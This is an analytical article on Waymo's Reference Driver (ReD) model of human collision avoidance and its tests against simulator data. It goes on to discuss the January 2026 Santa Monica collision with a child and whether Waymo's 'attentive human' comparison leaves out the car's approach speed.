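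The program finds a new plan through a limited search. It draws 100 candidate plans, keeps the best ten, draws another 100 similar to those, and repeats this for ten rounds. This search can miss a good escape route, as a hurried person can. The simulated driver also uses one foot for both pedals and takes 0.2 seconds to move between them.

Finally, the driver picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

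$$G = -\sum_{\tau}\bigl(g_{\text{pragmatic}} + g_{\text{epistemic}}\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the plan's future steps. Pragmatic value measures how well the expected outcome fits the driver's preferences. Epistemic value measures how much the plan would reveal about an uncertain situation, for example by giving a better view around an obstacle.

When Schumann and colleagues removed epistemic value from the model, only its reaction times behind a braking car changed significantly. They acknowledge that without it the model would resemble an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty. In these tests, then, minimising free energy mostly means choosing the plan with the lowest total penalty, much as Geisslinger's planner does. The model resembles a person mainly because of the delays and limits surrounding that choice.

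### A braking response of 1.4 seconds

In one simulation, the modelled driver follows another car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds behind it. The car ahead then brakes hard.

| Time after the car ahead brakes | What the modelled driver does |
|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | Perceives the braking, and surprise starts to build up quickly |
| 1.2 seconds | Reaches the threshold and chooses emergency braking |
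| 1.4 seconds | Finishes changing pedals and starts to slow down |

The car travels 21 metres before it begins to slow. The driver could have swerved into the next lane instead of slowing, but the model penalised leaving the lane more than losing speed.

### What the modelled driver wants

That choice depends on preferences that the researchers wrote into the model. The modelled driver prefers to:

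- keep to the speed at which the simulation started
- stay in lane and on the road
- accelerate, brake and steer gently
- avoid collisions, or at least hit more slowly
- keep enough distance to stop if the other vehicle brakes suddenly

Each preference has a number attached. Being on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane costs 1,000 per step, and leaving the road costs 15,000. After a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the penalty is 10,000. The penalty for driving at speed v instead of the preferred speed v<sub>0</sub> is

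$$\frac{(v - v_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

By this formula, the penalty for standing still is 450 per step if the driver wanted to travel at 15 metres per second, and 1,250 if the driver wanted to travel at 25. The penalty for using the opposite lane is 1,000, which falls between the two. This helps to explain why the modelled driver tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, although harsh braking also carries a penalty.

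Schumann and colleagues set 13 of the 26 main parameters by hand to make the model's behaviour resemble people's, usually after trying three or four values for each. They took most of the others from earlier research. The fit depended most on λ and the penalty for collisions. Changing the penalties for leaving the lane or the road made no significant difference, so the tests provide little evidence about how much real drivers mind doing either.

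The collision penalty also doesn't measure how much people dread a crash. If the researchers doubled every preference and halved λ, the model's driver would care twice as much about everything but respond half as readily to each unit of surprise. Surprise would build up at the same rate and, leaving epistemic value aside, the plans would rank in the same order, so the model would behave identically. This is a small case of a problem described by Armstrong and Mindermann, that we can't tell from behaviour alone what people want and how they act on it.

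The model measures a collision's severity only by the relative speed of the impact and ignores the number and ages of the people in the other vehicle. Each test involved a single other vehicle, and none required a choice between victims, so the results don't show whether a driver would steer into a parked van to spare a child. The model would also need an addition to represent noticing the child. Looming describes objects straight ahead, and Schumann and colleagues say that detecting a pedestrian who steps in from the side depends on other visual cues.

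### Three conflicts, compared with people

The first test used the braking car. Schumann and colleagues ran 896 simulations with different speeds and gaps, and compared them with published data on human braking. Like people, the modelled driver generally reacted sooner when the gap was shorter, and braked harder when a collision was closer. The researchers could not properly check the model's choices between braking and swerving, because few studies have measured how people make that choice.

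For the second test, they used an experiment at the University of Leeds. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put drivers in a simulator, where an oncoming car suddenly steered towards their lane. There were three versions of this incursion:

- In the steep version, the car cut across at a sharp angle and left a gap on the side of the opposite lane. Most participants escaped that way.
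- In the shallow version, the car only partly entered the lane, and participants typically passed it on the side of the shoulder.
- In the medium version, the car headed straight for the participant, and most participants crashed.

All three versions gave drivers the same time before a collision, so urgency does not explain the crashes. Johnson and colleagues attribute them to uncertainty about whether the oncoming car would continue across the lane or turn back, which kept drivers from finding a clearly safe way out until it was too late.

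In the steep and shallow versions, the modelled driver escaped in the same directions as people did, and in the medium version it crashed in 82.3% of runs. The pattern matches human behaviour well, but the numbers can only be compared loosely because just 21 or 22 people drove each version. If 80% of them crashed, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

Steering times matched less well. People took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond after the oncoming car began to turn, and the model's times fell in the same range. But people steered soonest in the shallow version and latest in the steep one, a trend the model did not reproduce. In the shallow version it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many participants in the steep version braked first and steered only at the end, while the model relied more on steering.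 They don't know why the model and people differ in this way. Half a second is a large error for a benchmark, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time.

The third test is the most convincing, because the researchers changed none of the parameters to fit it. In a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, a car turned right at a red light into the path of drivers who had a green light. Most drivers avoided the car when it pulled out from a standstill, but drivers often crashed when it turned without stopping. The model showed the same pattern, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. The human sample was again small, with 26 people for each version.

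The modelled driver's reaction times varied less than people's in both simulator comparisons. The researchers used one set of parameters throughout, so the model represents a single driver rather than a population.

Schumann and colleagues also tried ADAPT, a system that had learned to predict traffic from recordings, in the Leeds scenario. Its predictions did not match what people did, probably in part because its training data contained few critical situations.

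### When a better driver is a worse copy

Schumann and colleagues then had the model evaluate ten times as many plans. The modelled driver's crash rate fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium incursion and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow one. Avoiding more crashes made it less like the participants, most of whom had crashed in the medium incursion.

Researchers who model human drivers have to restrict the model's planning to what a frightened person can manage, because otherwise it avoids crashes that people have. Engineers have no reason to restrict a self-driving car this way. Removing other human features from the model also prevented some crashes, but had drawbacks.

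| Feature removed | Crashes avoided | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual build-up of surprise | All those with the car that turned without stopping | Braked to a halt in most shallow incursions and could no longer move aside |
| Uncertainty about the other vehicle's path | All those in the incursion and junction tests | Could swerve into a car that returned to its own lane |
| Expectation that others follow norms | Nearly all those at the junction, and some in the medium incursion | Crashed more in shallow incursions and was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic |

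The second row shows how hindsight can mislead. A driver who swerves early looks skilful if the oncoming car keeps crossing, but the same swerve could cause a crash if that car turns back. In all three versions of the Leeds scenario the car kept to its path, so the tests favoured drivers who were confident that it would and swerved early.

Some human limits are therefore useful, and others are only handicaps. Expecting others to obey the rules lets traffic flow, and waiting for more information can be sensible when either escape route might close. The time it takes to move a foot between pedals has no such benefit. A designer who wanted to borrow from human drivers would have to decide which limits are useful, and could not tell this from how closely a model fits human data.

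### The driver who never looks away

Waymo's earlier benchmark, NIEON, modelled a better driver, one who is non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used it in simulations of conflicts that another road user had started. The company's software had to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, but not necessarily in each one.

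NIEON's reaction time starts when the situation first becomes surprising, a moment that people could mark in a recording by following written guidelines. After the reaction time, its braking increases at a constant rate up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. For each scenario, Kusano and colleagues simulated braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counted the response with the best outcome.

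This gave NIEON an advantage no driver has, because a person must pick a direction before knowing the outcome. Kusano and colleagues acknowledged this, and that no human population drives at NIEON's level, since everybody sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo (2022) reported that its own software consistently outperformed NIEON in simulated collisions.

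ReD covers more of what a driver does. The model itself determines when to react, chooses between braking and steering while the outcome is still uncertain, and can change its plan halfway through. Waymo also notes that ReD needs no human annotation, so the company could run it on thousands of scenarios.

ReD's extra realism can make the test easier to pass. Suppose a car crashes in 60 of 100 medium incursions. It would beat the published version of ReD, which crashes in about 82. But if one of NIEON's three fixed manoeuvres prevented a crash in half of those incursions, NIEON would crash in only 50, and the car would fail against it. The figures for the car and NIEON are invented, but NIEON's score always benefits from hindsight that ReD doesn't have.

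### From simulator participants to "careful and competent"

Schumann and colleagues present their work as a model of how human drivers avoid collisions. In its announcement, Waymo calls the model a benchmark for a careful, competent human driver, a phrase that British law and United Nations rules use for a standard of good driving. Waymo thus turns a description of what people did into a standard for what a car should do.

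The modelled driver is never drunk, tired or busy with a phone. About a tenth of the Canadian participants showed no noticeable reaction before hitting the car that turned without stopping, possibly because they were distracted, and the model leaves out such lapses. The modelled driver's crashes in the medium incursion do not prove carelessness. If attentive people cannot tell where an oncoming car will go, a court might well excuse them for hitting it.

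But leaving out distraction only makes the model as good as an attentive driver. Schumann and colleagues tuned it to match what participants typically did, not what the most skilful did. That is a much lower standard than the trainee-examiner standard that the Dutch vehicle authority reportedly uses.

Their choice of data also favoured surprise over foresight. Each Canadian participant met three conflicts, but the researchers used only the first, because people's reactions and crash rates changed once they had reason to expect trouble. That is the right choice for studying surprise, but less obviously right for a benchmark of careful driving, because a careful driver expects some trouble at junctions.

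A careful driver might also have approached more slowly. The tests don't show whether one would have, because the modelled driver's preferred speed is whatever speed the simulation starts with. Waymo says that ReD can also represent drivers who anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict, but the three comparisons with human data test only what happens after another vehicle has created the danger. Waymo's own figures suggest that earlier caution can matter more. In 2022 the company reported that, in a simulation study, its software had prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early for a turning vehicle.

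### Whether the industry should share this benchmark

Waymo wants others to use ReD too. It is working with researchers, regulators and the standards organisation SAE to agree on how to use driver models, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, argues for a shared and scientifically grounded method. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) supports the need for one, reporting that companies publish safety data inconsistently, which leaves no common standard for judging their claims. Waymo itself claims a 94% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 220 million miles without a human driver. A shared driver model would let a regulator test every company's software in the same traffic conflicts and judge it against the same modelled driver, though it would not make crash statistics like Waymo's comparable.

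Other research gives reasons to adopt such a model slowly. After testing the two United Nations driver models, Olleja and colleagues argued that any model used in a regulation must first be checked against real near-crashes, in every type of scenario it is meant to cover and on several measures of safety. ReD partly meets this standard. Schumann and colleagues checked it on crashes, timing and choice of manoeuvre, but the evidence on steering comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. The field also has few experts. Gustav Markkula, for example, worked on both Olleja's critique and the Leeds experiment with Waymo.

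Independent evidence favours ReD over simpler models on one point. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator data with recordings of real driving, found that drivers facing an oncoming vehicle notice it, then wait before responding. ReD can reproduce this wait, while a benchmark with one fixed reaction time would describe these drivers inaccurately.

ReD's coverage is narrow for a benchmark. Schumann and colleagues tested it against one vehicle that never reacted to it, in scenarios from Britain and North America, and warn that its assumptions about traffic norms may not hold elsewhere. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing reference models for handling only one to three other road users, and proposes learning a reference driver from large amounts of human driving instead. ADAPT's poor result shows that learned models can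 have problems too.

In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object to the emphasis on collisions in scenario testing in general. They want tests to assess all of a car's driving and to match what regulators will monitor once the car is on the road. A car could match ReD in every emergency and still follow too closely or crowd cyclists the rest of the time.

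Waymo also has an interest in the result, since it helped build the model and uses it to assess its own cars. Publishing the code addresses part of this concern, because outsiders can rerun the tests and change the parameters. But the licence covers only non-commercial uses such as research and teaching, so it does not let a rival manufacturer use the code to develop its own cars.

If a regulator adopted ReD, someone would still have to choose its settings. Changing only the number of plans it may consider can move the "competent" driver's crash rate in medium incursions from about half to more than four fifths. The same kind of choice affects any claim about what a human driver would have done in a particular crash, including Waymo's claim after its car hit a child in Santa Monica.

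## The Santa Monica collision: which human driver is the comparison

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. Critics replied that a careful driver would have been going more slowly to begin with. Both may be right, because they are comparing the car to different drivers.

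### What happened on 24th Street

The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). At about 8:30, during the school drop-off, the car let out a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside.

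Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went forward, then hurried through the gap between her vehicle and the large SUV in front and across the road. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of its width from the left. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

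The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and describes the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account draws on video from the school and the car, so its description of the vehicles as a queue is probably more accurate. Either way, the stopped vehicles hid anyone behind them. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

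The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph. About 40 feet (12 metres) earlier it had been 15 mph, and both stretches were school zones. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before the crash. It may have been, but its speed of 17 mph before braking doesn't prove this. With the reaction time and brakes assumed in the example of the parked van, the car would have needed just under 5 metres to react and brake. That leaves about 7 metres after the limit rose, enough for a car that had just turned the corner to accelerate gently from 15 to 17 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph stretch. Newton also reports that the board cleared the car of recklessness, but the board's preliminary account draws no conclusion about fault.

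Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA had announced an outcome by early December 2026. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it obeyed the speed limits, and what it did after the impact. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the January investigation on 9 November without reporting a result. By then NHTSA had also opened a new inquiry into Waymo cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update meant to prevent this.

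### The driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph, but the impact speed comes only from Waymo. The company's crash report to NHTSA also lists 6 mph (reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2026).

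Waymo did not name the model. It was probably NIEON, which models a driver who never looks away, since the paper on the newer Reference Driver did not appear until June.

The phrase "in this same situation" matters more than the choice of model. Waymo's published tests of NIEON start when another road user creates a conflict. If the company did the same here, it put the imagined driver where its car was, at 17 mph, with the girl emerging at the same moment. The comparison would then measure only how quickly each driver brakes. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made this narrower claim when he told US senators that the system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive driver, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*.

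The difference between 6 and 14 mph matters for injury. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has 5.4 times as much at 14 mph as at 6. The girl would not have absorbed all of that energy, but her risk of serious injury also rises with impact speed in Geisslinger's harm formula.

Waymo gave no estimate of that risk. Some of its supporters argued on social media that a human driver would have gravely injured or even killed the girl, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by an advocate of driving automation. Waymo's own figures don't establish this. At 14 mph (23 km/h), the human driver's car would have been below 30 km/h, and in the crash research that Davnall quotes, pedestrians are far less likely to die at 30 km/h than at 50.

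### Slowing down before there is a child to see

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) argues in response that a careful and competent driver adjusts to the risks of a scene before anyone runs out. Children run out from between stopped vehicles during school drop-off, so a driver should expect this and slow down. Koopman also thinks the model is NIEON, and points out that it omits any caution the car should have shown before the girl was visible.

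Koopman makes the same argument about a crash six days earlier, in which a driver opened the door of a parked car into the path of a robotaxi run by Zoox. Zoox said its car could not have avoided the door. Koopman replies that a driver who sees someone in a newly parked car can slow down or move over in case the door opens, though nobody outside Zoox knows whether its car had that chance.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. On this view, a careful driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by driving differently outside the school or taking another route.

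Koopman's essay is less fair when it contrasts the careful driver with a robot that drives at the speed limit until it sees an obstacle. The Waymo car was driving 8 mph below the limit. It may have been driving slowly because of the children, or it may still have been accelerating after its turn. Koopman admits that outsiders don't know which, but refuses to credit Waymo with caution it hasn't claimed. That is a sensible way to read a company's statement, but it doesn't show how the car behaved.

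Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release video of the collision, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since described her movements, but video might show whether the car's cameras captured any of them, perhaps through the windows of the queuing vehicles, and how the car drove past the other children. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify without the video.

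NHTSA asked Waymo for all video starting 30 seconds before contact, which is long enough to show the whole approach. It also asked how the company works out the speed limit in a school zone and how its cars detect groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

### What a few miles per hour would have changed

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approach speed. It uses Waymo's three figures of 17, 6 and 14 mph. It assumes that the girl steps out the same distance ahead of the car whatever its speed, that the software always starts braking at the same point, and that the brakes slow the car at a constant rate. Then

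$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{approach}}^2 - 2ad$$

where a is the rate of braking and d is the distance over which it acts. For the Waymo car, 17² − 6² is 289 − 36, or 253, so 2ad is 253. Braking over that distance takes 253 off the square of any starting speed. The car would therefore have stopped in time from √253, or 15.9 mph. Approaching little more than 1 mph slower would have prevented the collision.

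For the human, 17² − 14² is 93, or 37% of the car's 253. If the human brakes as hard as the car did, they cover the other 63% of the car's braking distance before they start to brake. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, that 63% is about 2 metres, which takes a quarter of a second at 17 mph. Waymo's imagined driver is therefore quick, starting to brake only a quarter of a second after the software. A human who approaches more slowly covers less ground in that time and has more room to brake.

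| Approach speed | Impact speed, software | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The human drivers in the last column all have the same reflexes, so how the car compares with them depends on their approach speed. Waymo compared its car with the driver who approaches at 17 mph, and the car did much better. A driver approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl at the same speed as the car did, and one approaching at 11 mph would not have hit her.

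The exact speeds are uncertain because real brakes take a moment to reach full force. The calculation probably understates the benefit of slowing down, since a slower car covers less ground while its software reacts. A slower car would also have reached the girl slightly later, and she was nearly out of its way.

### What people actually do near schools

The best reply for Waymo is that few drivers are as careful as the one Koopman describes. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones. On 24th Street, even a driver who obeyed the limit could have been going 25 mph. In the calculation above, that driver hits the girl at almost full speed, with about 17 times the energy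 of the Waymo car's impact. If people typically drive past the school like that, a typical driver would have hit her much harder than the Waymo did. Riggs gave no measurements, so it is unclear how many people do.

Waymo's overall record also supports it. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that its cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). This is good evidence that the cars prevent injuries in general, but a fleet could have these figures and still drive too fast outside schools, where it does little of its driving. Streetsblog USA, which considers the human standard too low, points out that the study also left out dangers such as passing school buses.

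A second reply is that hindsight makes caution look easy. Changing Lanes warns that if "careful" means whatever would have prevented the crash, no car can ever be cleared of blame. Two professional drivers might pass the same queue at different speeds without either being at fault, but software must be given the right speed in advance. The essay concedes that this objection is weak in the Santa Monica case, because any experienced driver would recognise that children, a crossing guard and stopped vehicles outside a school signal danger.

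It proposes fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what their cars perceived and did, and regulators would promise not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. This would give designers a definite target, but where a speed limit applies matters as much as the speed it sets. A 15 mph limit already covered part of the route, and by the calculation above, a car that kept to it for another 40 feet would have stopped in time. A careful driver would allow for children running out beyond the sign too.

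The objection Changing Lanes takes most seriously is that a stricter standard delays cars that could replace drunk and distracted drivers. It answers that the same reasoning would excuse any behaviour around children, as long as the car did better than the average driver overall. Slowing down near schools also adds very little travel time. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 mph takes about four seconds longer.

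Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the car had to choose between victims once the girl appeared. Vehicles filled the opposite lane, and the car braked, as Davnall's rule recommends. A preference for the young over the old, or for pedestrians over passengers, would have made no difference. The choice that could have spared her came a few seconds earlier, when the software set the car's speed past a line of stopped vehicles outside a school. Slowing down would have delayed a car with no passenger by a few seconds and lowered the risk to a child it could not yet see. Setting that speed may have been the real moral choice in this collision. A comparison that begins when the child appears leaves it out, because it assumes the human driver would have been going as fast as the car was.
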